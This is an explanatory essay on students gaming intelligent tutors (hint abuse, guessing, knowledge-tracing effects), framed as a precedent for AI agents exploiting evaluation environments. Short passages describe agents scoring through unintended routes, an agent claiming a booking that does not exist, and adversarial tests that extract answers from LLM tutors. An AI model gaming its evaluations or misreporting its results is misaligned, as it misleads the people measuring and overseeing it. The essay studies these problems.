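# Gaming the system in intelligent tutors as a precedent for environment exploitation

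## What an intelligent tutor is and what counts as gaming it

In educational research, gaming the system means trying to succeed in a learning environment by exploiting its properties instead of learning the material and using it. Researchers have studied the behaviour mainly in intelligent tutors, which are programs that set problems, check each step, offer hints and keep a running estimate of the student's skills. A tutor has to help students who are stuck, but students who have not tried can use the same help to get through the problems. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* that 10 to 40 per cent of students game at least some of the time, depending on the system.

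People who test AI agents (programs that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) have a problem that looks similar. An agent can earn a high score without having the skill the score is meant to measure. How similar the two problems are remains an open question.

### How a Cognitive Tutor works

Much of the research on gaming comes from Cognitive Tutors, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed mainly for school mathematics. In the 2001–2002 school year, more than 125,000 American students used the algebra and geometry courses, usually spending two days a week at the computer and three in ordinary lessons.

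*Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002) describes a typical problem. A hot-air balloon is at 350 feet and rising at 90 feet per minute. A blimp at 8,500 feet starts to descend at 250 feet per minute. The student must find how long the blimp takes to reach one mile and when the two aircraft will be at the same height. The student works in a sheet of empty cells, labelling the columns, entering the units and writing a formula for each aircraft: 90X + 350 for the balloon and 8500 − 250X for the blimp, where X is the time in minutes. To answer the first question, the student converts a mile to 5,280 feet, solves 5280 = 8500 − 250X and types 12.88 into a cell. The tutor checks each entry immediately, as a separate step.

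The tutor uses a cognitive model, a set of if–then rules for solving a particular kind of problem. For example, if the goal is to solve X + a = b for X, one rule is to subtract a from both sides. As the student works, the program runs the model and compares each entry with the moves the rules allow at that point. It accepts correct entries and rejects wrong ones, flagging them in red and adding a brief message if the error matches a common misconception. It doesn't explain the error at length, so that the student has a chance to reflect on it.

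A student can also ask for a hint at any step. In the algebra tutor, the first hint generally names a goal, the second gives general advice on reaching it, and the third gives concrete advice for the case at hand. The last hint in a sequence, called the bottom-out hint, states the answer or exactly what to enter. Earlier software supplied answers on demand, and students overused the feature, a form of gaming that did not yet have that name. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, the 2004 paper that began the systematic study of gaming, Baker, Corbett and colleagues cite this overuse as one reason designers introduced hints in stages.

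The tutor also estimates the probability that the student has learned each skill, and updates that estimate whenever a step calls for the skill. This procedure is known as knowledge tracing. Only a correct answer on the first try counts in the student's favour. A "skill meter" on the screen shows one bar per skill, with a checkmark once the estimate is high enough to count as mastery. The tutor picks problems that exercise the skills still lacking a checkmark, and keeps the student in a section until every skill has one.

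This arrangement, which educators call mastery learning, should keep students from advancing by guessing, because a right answer on the fifth attempt is no evidence of knowledge. But Baker and colleagues saw two gaps that could let a patient student get through the curriculum without learning it. The tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, which the student may remember. Teachers also reported moving students on to the next lesson to keep them from falling too far behind the class.

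ASSISTments, another tutor that recurs in this research, differs in some of these parts. It presents a whole problem, modelled on a Massachusetts state examination, and breaks it into steps only when the student makes an error or has difficulty. Its hints also eventually give the answer. The version that Baker and colleagues studied had no mastery requirement, because it drew problems from fixed sets instead of choosing them by an estimate of the student's skills.

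### What counts as gaming

The 2004 paper defined gaming as behaviour aimed at getting correct answers and advancing through the curriculum by "systematically taking advantage of regularities in the software's feedback and help". One of its two examples was hint abuse, where the student asks for hints in quick succession until the tutor gives the answer. The other was systematic guessing, where the student enters 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or clicks every checkbox in turn, until the tutor accepts something. A year later Baker widened the definition to cover any educational environment and any exploitable property of it. The wider definition includes choosing to work on material already memorised, restarting problems because a tutor saves only at the end of each one, and posting irrelevant messages to an online course discussion.

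Both definitions depend on what the student is trying to do, but an observer sees only clicks and typing, so some cases are hard to classify. LearnLab's *Help abuse*, a short definition from a learning-research centre, describes students who click "next" too fast to read anything, stop at the bottom-out hint, study it for some time and then do what it says. These students may be copying, or they may be working out why the answer is right. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argued in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* that a student may skip the abstract hints because a solved example is more useful, and then learn from it. They used response times in the tutor's logs to separate good uses of the bottom-out hint from bad ones, and their model predicted learning. Rushing to the last hint is therefore a reason to suspect gaming, but not proof of it.

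Baker and colleagues also distinguished gaming, which takes advantage of loopholes in a system, from cheating, which directly violates its rules. Their example was the SAT, the American college admissions test. Preparation companies openly teach students how the test's designers build questions, so that students can guess better when they don't know an answer. Most people accept this, but few would accept smuggling in the answers. Using an equivalent technique in a tutor is misuse, because the student is there to learn.

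So a rulebook can settle whether somebody cheated, but whether a loophole matters depends on what the environment is for. The SAT example also supports a point not made in the paper it comes from. Points that a student gains by using the structure of the questions are legitimate, but they make the score a less accurate measure of mathematics or reading.

### Where the term came from

The behaviour is almost as old as computer-based teaching. Tait, Hartley and Anderson reported it in 1973 among students learning arithmetic by teletype, a typewriter-like terminal connected to a computer. According to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), researchers in the 1970s noticed that some students quickly took the correct answer from the feedback and moved on without processing the rest.

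Over the next thirty years, researchers repeatedly observed the behaviour and named parts of it. Aleven and Koedinger wrote of "hint abuse" in 2000, and *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) still uses the phrase for rapid hint requests without meaningful engagement. Some people called the whole phenomenon "sleazing", a term coined by a high-school student that was too rude for most publications. In *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on the first eight years of the work, Baker recalls holding a contest to find a better term. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won it in 2003 with "gaming the system", which first appeared in print in two papers the following year.

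The name "gaming the system" let researchers treat hint abuse and systematic guessing as forms of the same behavior and look for it outside tutors. It also connected the classroom with other places where people meet a target without doing what the target is meant to measure, such as school accountability schemes and the English health service. But a senior colleague had warned Baker that gaming was so complex that it must have many causes, and Baker came to agree.

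Baker also regretted classing gaming as "off-task behaviour", as the 2004 paper's title does. The label grouped it with chatting, surfing the web and staring into space. The team had set out to study off-task behaviour in general and added gaming to the list of things that observers recorded. The paper counted students as on task only if their primary goal was to learn from the material, so merely looking at the screen did not qualify. But a student who games is busy with the software, and the group dropped the classification after that one paper. Later work tends to separate the two. For example, *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) places off-task behaviour outside the system and gaming within it.

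Zhang and colleagues have since found signs that students who game may be thinking hard. They asked ten university students to think aloud while using a chemistry tutor. When gaming, the students often spoke at greater length than at other times, and they were more likely to process information and notice errors, but less likely to plan. These findings may not apply to a class of thirteen-year-olds, because the students were paid volunteers and a researcher prompted them whenever they fell silent. Baker reports that students can also game differently in a laboratory. One colleague's students stopped gaming there when she told them to, whereas students in classrooms typically resumed as soon as the teacher walked away. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that students who game have simply stopped thinking.

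### What a score should show

Corbett presented the algebra tutor as a way to assess students as well as teach them. It has the three elements that the US National Research Council had said any scientific assessment needs: a model of how students think, tasks in which to observe them, and a method for inferring what they know from what they do. A checkmark in the skill meter is therefore a test result, a claim that the student has that skill.

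Specialists in educational measurement use the term "construct" for the intended skill, the ability that a score should reflect. A score has construct validity if it does reflect that skill. The American professional standards for testing, quoted in Lane's *Validity Evidence for Assessments* (1999), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores that a proposed use requires. By this definition, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. For example, a completed set of problems may be good evidence that a student spent Tuesday's lesson at the computer but poor evidence that the student can solve a linear equation.

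*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI, sorts the evidence into three types. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the whole skill or only the part that is easy to measure. Criterion validity concerns whether the score agrees with a separate measure of the skill, called an external criterion. The third type concerns whether the score correlates with related measures and not with unrelated ones. For gaming, the external criterion matters most. A paper test after the lesson has no hint button and does not turn wrong answers red, so a student who relied on those features has to do without them.

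An unintended route is a way to be scored as successful without using the intended skill. The bottom-out hint provides one if success means finishing the problem. It helps less if success means a checkmark in the skill meter, because the checkmark depends on correct first tries. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that an AI system's score supports a claim about a capability only when that capability remains necessary for success. Taken strictly, this condition fails in any tutor with a bottom-out hint. Yet many students never misuse the hints, and their finished problems are honest work. Shao and colleagues allow for this when they judge single runs, treating an exposed answer as harmless if the agent never uses it. The score looks the same in either case, so an examiner also needs to know something about how the examinee reached the answer.

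The setup for evaluating AI agents is more elaborate. An agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, the software that lets the model act step by step and see the results. An evaluation gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and tools such as a command line, a file editor or web search. The agent works in an environment, which is the set of files, databases and websites it can read or change. When it finishes, a grader scores the attempt, perhaps by running tests on the repaired program or by having another model judge the result. The transcript is the full record of the agent's actions, with its written reasoning where available. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no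 reservation. Benchmarks, the standard collections of such tasks, typically report only whether the agent passed or failed.

That leaves out a good deal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent may repair a fault by understanding the program or by copying the repair from the project's stored history. NIST, the US standards institute, observes that the ability to run code lets agents solve a task in many new ways that the evaluator did not intend, and calls this cheating. By the 2004 distinction, much of it would be gaming. Shao and colleagues note that ordinary searching, caching and reading of files can comply fully with the rules and still invalidate the measurement. The more neutral term "environment exploitation" covers any use of an unintended route in an interactive task, by a student or an AI agent,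 whether or not a rule forbids it.

Exploiting a loophole does not always raise the score. In one airline-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in the airline's policy. It used the gap to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

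## How hint abuse and systematic guessing work

A student who games a tutor has no special access to it. Every route uses features that are open to the whole class.

### Clicking through the hints

Staged hints let a student take only as much help as a step requires. A student who wants only the answer clicks "next" until the bottom-out hint gives it, then copies it into the cell. The tutor supplies each hint without checking whether the student has read the one before, and it accepts the copied entry because it is correct. The log shows several help requests about a second apart, often with no earlier attempt at the step, then a longer pause and a right answer.

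A student who asks for another hint after one second has not had time to read the first. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues describe a project that taught geometry students to use hints better. In the month after the project, the trained students spent 12 seconds on a hint before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds for students who had used the ordinary tutor.

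LearnLab reports that Aleven, McLaren and colleagues found in 2006 that students in one unit of the geometry tutor abused the hints on 36 per cent of their actions. The figure drops to 14 per cent if a run of rapid requests counts as a single action. Roll and colleagues cite the same work as finding that fast consecutive hint requests alone made up 30 per cent of actions.

The gap between 36 and 14 per cent gives a rough idea of how long the runs were. Out of every 100 actions, 36 were abuse and 64 were something else. For abuse to make up 14 per cent when each run is counted once, the 36 actions must form about 10 runs of three or four clicks each. Because one decision to skip the hints produces several log entries, a researcher who counts clicks will find much more gaming than one who counts decisions.

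### Guessing until the tutor accepts

Immediate feedback keeps an error in the first line from spoiling the rest of the problem, but it also makes systematic guessing possible. Each rejection rules out one answer, so a student who keeps trying new ones will soon reach the right one if there are only a few possibilities. In the log, this appears as a burst of wrong answers on one step, often in numerical order or in the order of the options on the screen, followed by the right answer.

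With four options and one correct answer, a student who never repeats a guess is equally likely to succeed on the first, second, third or fourth try, so the expected number of tries is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. For n options it is (n + 1) / 2. A student who guessed at random and forgot earlier tries would need four on average.

At two seconds a try, 2.5 tries take five seconds, which is less time than the students in the geometry project spent on one hint. Guessing takes longer when there are more possible answers. A whole number between 1 and 20 takes 10.5 tries on average, and counting up in whole numbers will never reach 12.88, the answer to the first question in the balloon problem. A student can test four checkboxes in four clicks if the tutor marks each one separately, but needs eight tries on average if it accepts only the complete correct set, because there are 15 combinations with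 at least one box ticked.

Some students may guess because they believe that "making an error is better than asking for a hint", which Roll and colleagues list among the mistaken beliefs that their analysis of the logs suggested. In a tutor that credits only correct first tries, students get no credit for either.

### Both routes in a log

The invented log below uses the balloon and blimp problem, except that the student picks the unit from a menu of four. Times are in minutes and seconds. The last column shows what an honest but struggling student might have done at the same point.

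| Time | Step | Student's action | Tutor's response | Honest but struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Unit for the blimp's rate of descent | Chooses "feet" | Rejected | Could easily make the same mistake |
| 0:02 | Same | Chooses "minutes" | Rejected | Rereads the problem before choosing again |
| 0:04 | Same | Chooses "minutes per foot" | Rejected | Asks for a hint after two errors |
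| 0:05 | Same | Chooses "feet per minute" | Accepted | Gets here later, perhaps with help |
| 0:09 | Formula for the blimp's height | Asks for a hint | Find the height after X minutes | Tries a formula first, such as 250X |
| 0:10 | Same | Asks for the next hint | Start with the first height and subtract the height lost | Spends several seconds on the first hint and tries again |
| 0:11 | Same | Asks for the next hint | The blimp starts at 8,500 feet and loses 250 feet a minute | Tries again with these two numbers |
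| 0:12 | Same | Asks for the next hint | Enter 8500 − 250X | May need this hint too, and compares it with the failed attempts |
| 0:19 | Same | Enters 8500 − 250X | Accepted | Makes the same entry, after more work |
| 0:22 | Minutes until the blimp reaches one mile | Asks for a hint | Use your formula for the blimp's height | Tries the formula before asking |

The student has finished two steps in 19 seconds, but neither counts towards mastery. Getting the unit right took four tries, the most possible with a menu of four options.

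Several of these rows could come from an honest student's log. Anyone can pick the wrong unit, and a student who is badly stuck may need all four hints. The signs of gaming are this student's speed and the lack of any attempt at the formula before the first request for help. The seven seconds before the student enters the formula are harder to interpret, because the student may be using the last hint as a worked example.

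### Slower routes

Restarting works on a tutor that saves a student's work only at the end of each problem. Baker and colleagues mention this method without describing it, but a student could find the answers by guessing or clicking through the hints, quit before the end, reopen the problem and enter everything correctly. The tutor would then save only the flawless attempt. Unless a separate log kept the abandoned one, the only trace would be a suspiciously quick solution.

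Some tutors let students choose what to work on. A little control can improve motivation, but it also lets students choose material they have already memorised. Baker and colleagues credit this example to Jack Mostow, who worked on a reading tutor that listens to children. With such a tutor, a child could pick a familiar story and recite it instead of reading it. Every response in the log would be correct, and only the repeated choice of the same story would look odd.

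A more patient student can wait until the tutor runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, then enter remembered answers, which count as correct first tries. The log would show a long stretch of poor work, then a sudden improvement at the first repeated problem. If the teacher moves the student on before then, the log shows a new section starting while the skill bars for the previous section are still short.

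Students can also get answers from other people. In the 2004 classroom study, Baker and colleagues found that students who gamed more also talked more about the material with the teacher or their classmates (a correlation of 0.37). The students may have used these conversations to collect more answers, or teachers may have gone over to help students they saw gaming. When a student gets an answer from a neighbour, the tutor records only a pause and a correct first try, which it would count as evidence of skill.

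### How common gaming is

The 2008 review estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of students game at least some of the time, across a range of systems. This figure does not measure how often they game. In the 2004 study, observers watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, for 20 seconds at a time and about eight times each. They saw 24 per cent of the students gaming at least once, but gaming took up 3 per cent of the time. Only eight students, 11 per cent of those studied, gamed in more than a tenth of their observations.

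Eight short observations can easily miss a student who games now and then. If a student gamed a tenth of the time and the observations were independent, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. The share of students who ever gamed was therefore probably higher than 24 per cent. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, cite a 2024 study by Vanacore and colleagues that put the share at 94 per cent, though one hasty run of clicks is enough for a student to be counted.

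Counting sessions instead of students gives lower numbers, at least in ASSISTments. In *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, Meng and Lin (2026) used simple rules to flag gaming, such as a wrong answer in under two seconds. They flagged 7.4 per cent of sessions in one ASSISTments dataset and 3.9 per cent in another. Using the same approach, they flagged 31.2 per cent in a set of student responses from Eedi, which is structured differently.

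In some of those sessions, the student was probably trying and failing. Two people independently labelled a sample from the first dataset, using summaries of what each student did. The rules had flagged 21 of the sessions on which the two coders agreed. The coders labelled only nine of these as gaming and seven as "wheel-spinning", which means practising a skill repeatedly without mastering it. If the same proportion held for every flagged session in that dataset, the share of sessions with gaming would fall from 7.4 per cent to about 3. The sample is small, but it suggests that a rule based on speed and hint use can easily misclassify struggling students as gaming.

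### Drawing answers out of a language model

A tutor built on a language model may use a conversation instead of a hint button. The designers instruct the model to ask guiding questions and not to give the solution, so a student who wants the answer has to talk the model into revealing it.

Kobler and colleagues used a language model to classify students' messages in 500 conversations between university students and AI tools. Conversations consisted mainly of answer-seeking in 66.5 per cent of cases on tools designed to guide students, and in 92 per cent on an unrestricted assistant. The comparison is loose because the unrestricted assistant served a different course, where students could use it for all their work. Answer-seeking is also not always gaming. One of the guided tools drilled students on old exam questions, so its designers wanted students to ask for questions and feedback, yet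 it scored lowest on the measure of exploratory learning.

The same biochemistry students used two of the tools, one after the other. The first gave answers when pressed, along with further questions. The second withheld answers until students showed some understanding, and students resisted its guidance about twice as much (0.33 against 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers suggest that tiredness near the end of the semester contributed. These conversations are also harder to interpret than a series of clicks. In the exam-practice course, the automated method classed 72 per cent of conversations as driven by assignments, while human readers classed only 7 per cent that way.

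*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested how often a determined student could get the answer from a tutor. One language model played a student who was after the answer, and another played the tutor, which had the correct solution and instructions not to reveal it. A simple rule searched each message for the final number, and a third model then judged whether the speaker had actually given the answer away. The main test used 240 mathematical word problems, 60 from each of four difficulty levels.

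Three general-purpose tutor models gave away the answer in 40, 46 and 75 per cent of conversations when given a fixed set of requests that the researchers had written. A fourth model, which its developers had trained to tutor without revealing answers, also gave away the answer in 75 per cent. Simulated students that wrote their own requests got the answer from the three general-purpose tutors in only 4 to 14 per cent of conversations. In most conversations they solved the problem themselves, despite instructions to extract the answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model for the student's role, the rates rose to 34, 70 and 82 per cent.

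Two safeguards reduced leakage. In one, the tutor reasoned about how to guide the student before replying. In the other, a second model checked the reply for the answer and a third rewrote it if needed. Against the trained student, either safeguard cut leakage in the largest of the three models from 70 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent. The most vulnerable model still gave the answer away in 38 per cent of conversations with the first safeguard and 61 per cent with the second. GPT-5, a much stronger model, withheld answers far more reliably, though its hints sometimes gave away too much. Most of the tutors were small open models and no human students took part, so the rates measure how easily these tutors leak answers, not how often students try to extract answers.

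Students can also ask a chatbot outside the tutor for an answer and type it in. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in ten years of data from ALEKS, a learning system sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on the word problems fell by 26.9 per cent. It fell by 31.3 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. The timing and the difference between problem types suggest that students were using chatbots, although solution times can't be used to tell where any particular answer came from.

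## What gaming does to learning and to the skill score

Gaming can reduce how much a student learns, and it can make the tutor's estimate of the student's skills wrong. Either can happen without the other. A student who clicks through every hint may learn nothing while the estimate correctly stays low. Another student may already know the skill and take hints out of impatience, which makes the estimate too low even though the student has missed very little learning.

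### The 2004 classroom study

Baker and colleagues used their 2004 study to test the time-on-task hypothesis, an older idea that students learn more the longer they engage with the material. If only lost time matters, a minute of gaming should reduce learning about as much as a minute of chatting.

The 70 students came from five classes at two suburban middle schools. They watched a narrated slide presentation about scatterplots, and the next day began a tutor lesson on the topic that took two class periods. They took the pre-test after the presentation so that any later gain would come from the tutor and not the slides. In each test, students drew a scatterplot from a data set that included two variables that didn't belong in the plot. The exercise had two versions, and each was the pre-test for half the students and the post-test for the other half.

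Two observers made the 563 observations, each lasting 20 seconds. They followed an order set before class and watched from the corner of the eye so that the student wouldn't notice. In each observation, they recorded only the first behaviour they saw. They never watched the same student at the same time, so the study has no direct measure of their agreement, but in a practice class their figures for individual students correlated at 0.79.

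The average score rose from 40 per cent on the pre-test to 71 per cent on the post-test. How much a student gamed predicted the post-test score better than any other behaviour did:

| Behaviour | Share of observed time | Correlation with post-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the system | 3% | −0.38 |
| Talking about something else | 11% | −0.19 |
| Inactivity | 3% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary off-task behaviour, such as reading a magazine | 1% | −0.08 |
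| Talking about the material | 4% | −0.24 |

Gaming was the only form of off-task behaviour that had a statistically significant correlation with post-test scores. It predicted those scores about as well as the pre-test did (0.32) or the end-of-course test used to measure general achievement (0.36). With both tests controlled for, the correlation between gaming and post-test scores was still −0.34. Students spent nearly four times as long chatting as gaming, so these results count against the simplest version of the time-on-task hypothesis.

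But students who gamed a lot also knew less to begin with. The eight who gamed in more than a tenth of their observations averaged 8 per cent on the pre-test, and none scored above 17 per cent. The 53 students whom observers never saw gaming averaged 49 per cent. Gaming might have been only a symptom of not knowing the material. To check this, the researchers compared the frequent gamers with the 24 non-gaming students who had also scored 17 per cent or less. Those 24 averaged 7 per cent on the pre-test and 68 per cent on the post-test, while the frequent gamers averaged 44 per cent on the post-test.

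From similar starting points, the gamers gained 36 points and the other group gained 61. *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2004), a second paper from the same year, reports that frequent gamers learned only two-thirds as much as similar students. However, one group had only eight students, and the 24-point gap has a p-value of 0.10. The reported test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 points in the gamers' favour to 53 points against them.

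The grouping of students is also unreliable. Seventeen students gamed at least once, and 3 per cent of 563 observations is about 17, so the observers probably saw most of these students gaming only once. A student seen gaming once in eight observations (12.5 per cent) would be in the high-gaming group, but one seen gaming once in eleven (9 per cent) would not. A student's group may therefore have depended partly on how often they were observed. Such random error usually weakens a correlation, so the true link could be stronger than −0.38. It could also be much weaker, because with 70 students the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.16 to −0.56. The difference between the correlations for gaming and for off-task chatting could easily be due to chance too.

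Students who discussed the mathematics more with classmates or the teacher also did worse on the post-test, and this association was unchanged after controlling for pre-test score and general achievement (−0.25). This is probably because struggling students talked more, not because discussion hurt their learning. If the controls failed to remove that difference between students, they may have failed to remove a similar one for gaming. The study gives good reason to suspect that gaming harms learning, but it can't establish that students would have learned more if they had gamed less.

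If gaming does cause harm, a small amount may matter so much because students game on exactly the steps they find hardest, a possibility the 2004 paper raises. A student who copies the answer never has to face the difficult step, whereas one who chats for a minute still has to come back to it. Later evidence fits this account. In *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning* (Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker, 2009), gaming tended to reduce how much students learned from the step they were on, while off-task behaviour tended to reduce how many steps they got through.

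### State tests and college

Later studies had many more students because they used detectors, programs that identify gaming from the log, instead of classroom observers. In *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*, San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013) ran detectors over about 2.1 million logged actions by 3,747 students who had used ASSISTments in middle school, mostly between 2004 and 2007. They then looked up which students had enrolled in college.

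The detectors' average estimate of gaming was 2.6 per cent for students who went to college and 4.1 per cent for those who didn't. With gaming as the only predictor, each additional standard deviation of it multiplied the odds of enrolling by 0.731. About 58 per cent of all the students enrolled, and for a student with that chance, one standard deviation more gaming would lower it to 50 per cent. Off-task behaviour hardly differed between the two groups (30.0 and 30.4 per cent), which matches the 2004 pattern, this time in a sample more than fifty times as large.

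The link between gaming and college enrolment disappeared when San Pedro and colleagues put all their measures into one model. The odds ratio for gaming was 0.954 (p = 0.40), and their model-selection procedure dropped it. Gaming could still affect enrolment. The full model also controlled for students' estimated knowledge and share of correct answers, so if gaming makes students less likely to go to college by making them learn less, the model would remove that effect. But the result is equally consistent with gaming being only a sign of weak mathematics.

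Zambrano and Baker (2024), in *Long-Term Prediction from Topic-Level Knowledge and Engagement in Mathematics Learning*, also found that knowledge tended to be the most relevant predictor of enrolment, with mastery of functions the most important topic. In *Affective States and State Tests*, Pardos, Baker and colleagues (2014) predicted ASSISTments students' end-of-year state mathematics scores with high accuracy from a combination of emotional states, disengaged behaviour and performance in the tutor. Gaming was one of several predictors, so the model's accuracy is little evidence about gaming by itself.

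Some data show no link between gaming and learning. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues applied an established detector to 129 students using an algebra tutor and found a correlation of −0.02 between gaming and learning gains. In one of the tutor's two versions, students who gamed more scored higher on the post-test because of the order of the lessons. Students gamed most on tasks with drop-down menus, which that version put in its later units. Stronger students reached those units sooner, did more of the menu tasks and so appeared to game more.

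Huang and colleagues then built a measure that compares each student's gaming with what is usual for the type of task, and it tracked learning better than the original detector in all three of their data sets. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because they treated a negative correlation with learning as a sign that a measure of gaming was valid. That is a reasonable way to improve a detector, but if researchers revise their measures until gaming correlates with poor learning, the correlation is no longer independent evidence that gaming is harmful.

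### Gaming that does no harm

A student who has already mastered a skill loses little by guessing through steps that practise it. Baker's group recognised early on that some students gamed the system and still learned well. It labelled the students whom observers had seen gaming "GAMED-HURT" if they learned poorly and "GAMED-NOT-HURT" otherwise. It then trained detectors to tell the two groups apart.

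The balance between the groups can shift from one year to the next. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues compared students from 2003 with students from the same suburban schools in 2004. The second cohort gamed 88 per cent more often, but a smaller proportion of its gamers learned poorly. A teacher who knew only how much each class gamed would have been misled about how well the gamers were learning. However, the labels describe only which learning outcome accompanied a student's gaming, and a student in the "hurt" group might have learned just as little without gaming.

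Bottom-out hints are a different case. Shih and colleagues argued that a student can learn from one, drawing on research which suggests that students learn best from a mixture of solved examples and problems to solve themselves. Much of the benefit seems to come from self-explanation, where students explain to themselves why each step of an example is right. On this view, learning depends on whether the student thinks about the last hint, whatever the reason for opening it.

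The log doesn't record thinking, so Shih and colleagues estimated it from response times. They assumed that a student thinks about the answer, enters it and then reflects on it. Reflection delays the student's next action, so the log counts that time towards the next step. Suppose a student typically enters an answer 8 seconds after a bottom-out hint and has never entered any answer in less than 1 second. Subtracting 1 second for typing leaves 7 seconds of thought before the answer. If the next action typically comes 9 seconds later, but only 5 seconds later when the student has completed a step without such a hint, the extra 4 seconds count as reflection. The estimated thinking time is then 11 seconds. The method uses each student's median times so that a few long interruptions don't distort the result.

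They tested it on data from an earlier experiment with a geometry tutor. Among 18 students using the ordinary tutor, time spent thinking about bottom-out hints had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gains, compared with only 0.23 for total time on the tutor. Another 19 students used a version that asked them to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem, which gave a more direct measure of reflection. In that group, the correlation between thinking time and learning gains was 0.41. Thinking time was unrelated to pre-test scores in both groups, so the result wasn't simply due to better-prepared students taking more care.

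The samples are small, and thoughtful students might learn more for other reasons. The results also don't show that skipping the earlier hints is as good as reading them. The method produces one figure per student, so a researcher can't use it to judge a single hint request.

### How knowledge tracing turns answers into an estimate

The effect on the skill score can be worked out exactly, because the standard form of knowledge tracing is a short piece of probability theory. Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four parameters for each skill:

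- L, the probability that the student knows the skill at the start
- T, the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it at any one opportunity to use it
- G, the probability of a correct answer from a student who doesn't know the skill (a guess)
- S, the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does know it (a slip)

A correct answer can come about in two ways. Either the student knows the skill and doesn't slip, or the student doesn't know it and guesses correctly:

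P(correct) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the student knew the skill, given a correct answer, is the first of these two terms divided by their sum:

P(known | correct) = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The same reasoning applies to a wrong answer, which is either a slip or a failed guess:

P(known | wrong) = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The student may also have learned the skill while working on the step. If K is the probability from whichever of the two formulas applies, the new estimate is:

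new L = K + (1 − K)T

This becomes the starting value for the next answer.

For a skill with L = 0.30, T = 0.10, G = 0.20 and S = 0.10, the probability that the student knew the skill after one correct answer is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66. Allowing for learning raises this to 0.69. If the first answer is wrong instead, the probability is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or 0.05, and allowing for learning raises that to 0.15.

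Now suppose a student copies the answer from the bottom-out hint three times in a row. The result depends entirely on how the tutor counts these steps:

| Steps completed | Copied answer counts as correct | Hint request counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

With a mastery threshold of 0.95, the first tutor would mark the skill as mastered after three copied answers, while the second would keep assigning problems.

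Thinking in odds makes it easier to see why the estimates diverge so quickly. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by (1 − S)/G, which is 4.5 here. A wrong answer multiplies them by S/(1 − G), which is one-eighth. The factor of 4.5 is right for students who answer for themselves, since those who know the skill answer correctly 90 per cent of the time and those who don't know it do so only 20 per cent of the time. But copying works equally well for everybody, so a copied answer carries no information about the skill and the correct factor is 1.

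The estimates in the second column also level off. With these parameters they cannot fall below about 0.11, however many hints the student takes, because the model assumes a 10 per cent chance of learning at every opportunity. That figure may be too high for a student who games. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* cites work by Gong and colleagues in which students who gamed showed little or no improvement with practice.

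### Scoring only the first attempt

Cognitive Tutors count in the second way, because only the first response to a step affects the estimate. The tutor records one error whether a student clicks through four hints or tries three wrong units before the right one, and the accepted answer that follows doesn't change the estimate.

A patient student can still advance. When a teacher moves the student on, the skill estimate does not change, so it still correctly records the skill as unlearned. Repeated problems distort the score more, because three remembered answers raise it to the 0.98 in the table.

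Lucky guesses also raise the estimate. One correct guess takes it from 0.30 to 0.69, though a wrong answer on the next step brings it back to 0.30. Three correct first tries in a row raise it above 0.95 from any starting point, even the minimum of 0.11. A student guessing blindly among four options needs 84 steps on average to get three in a row, and most students would find it easier to learn the skill. With two options, the average is only 14 steps.

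A tutor can defend against this by giving two-option steps a higher guess parameter. If G is 0.50 instead of 0.20, three correct answers raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.81, which is short of mastery. However, honest students then also need more correct answers to show that they know the skill.

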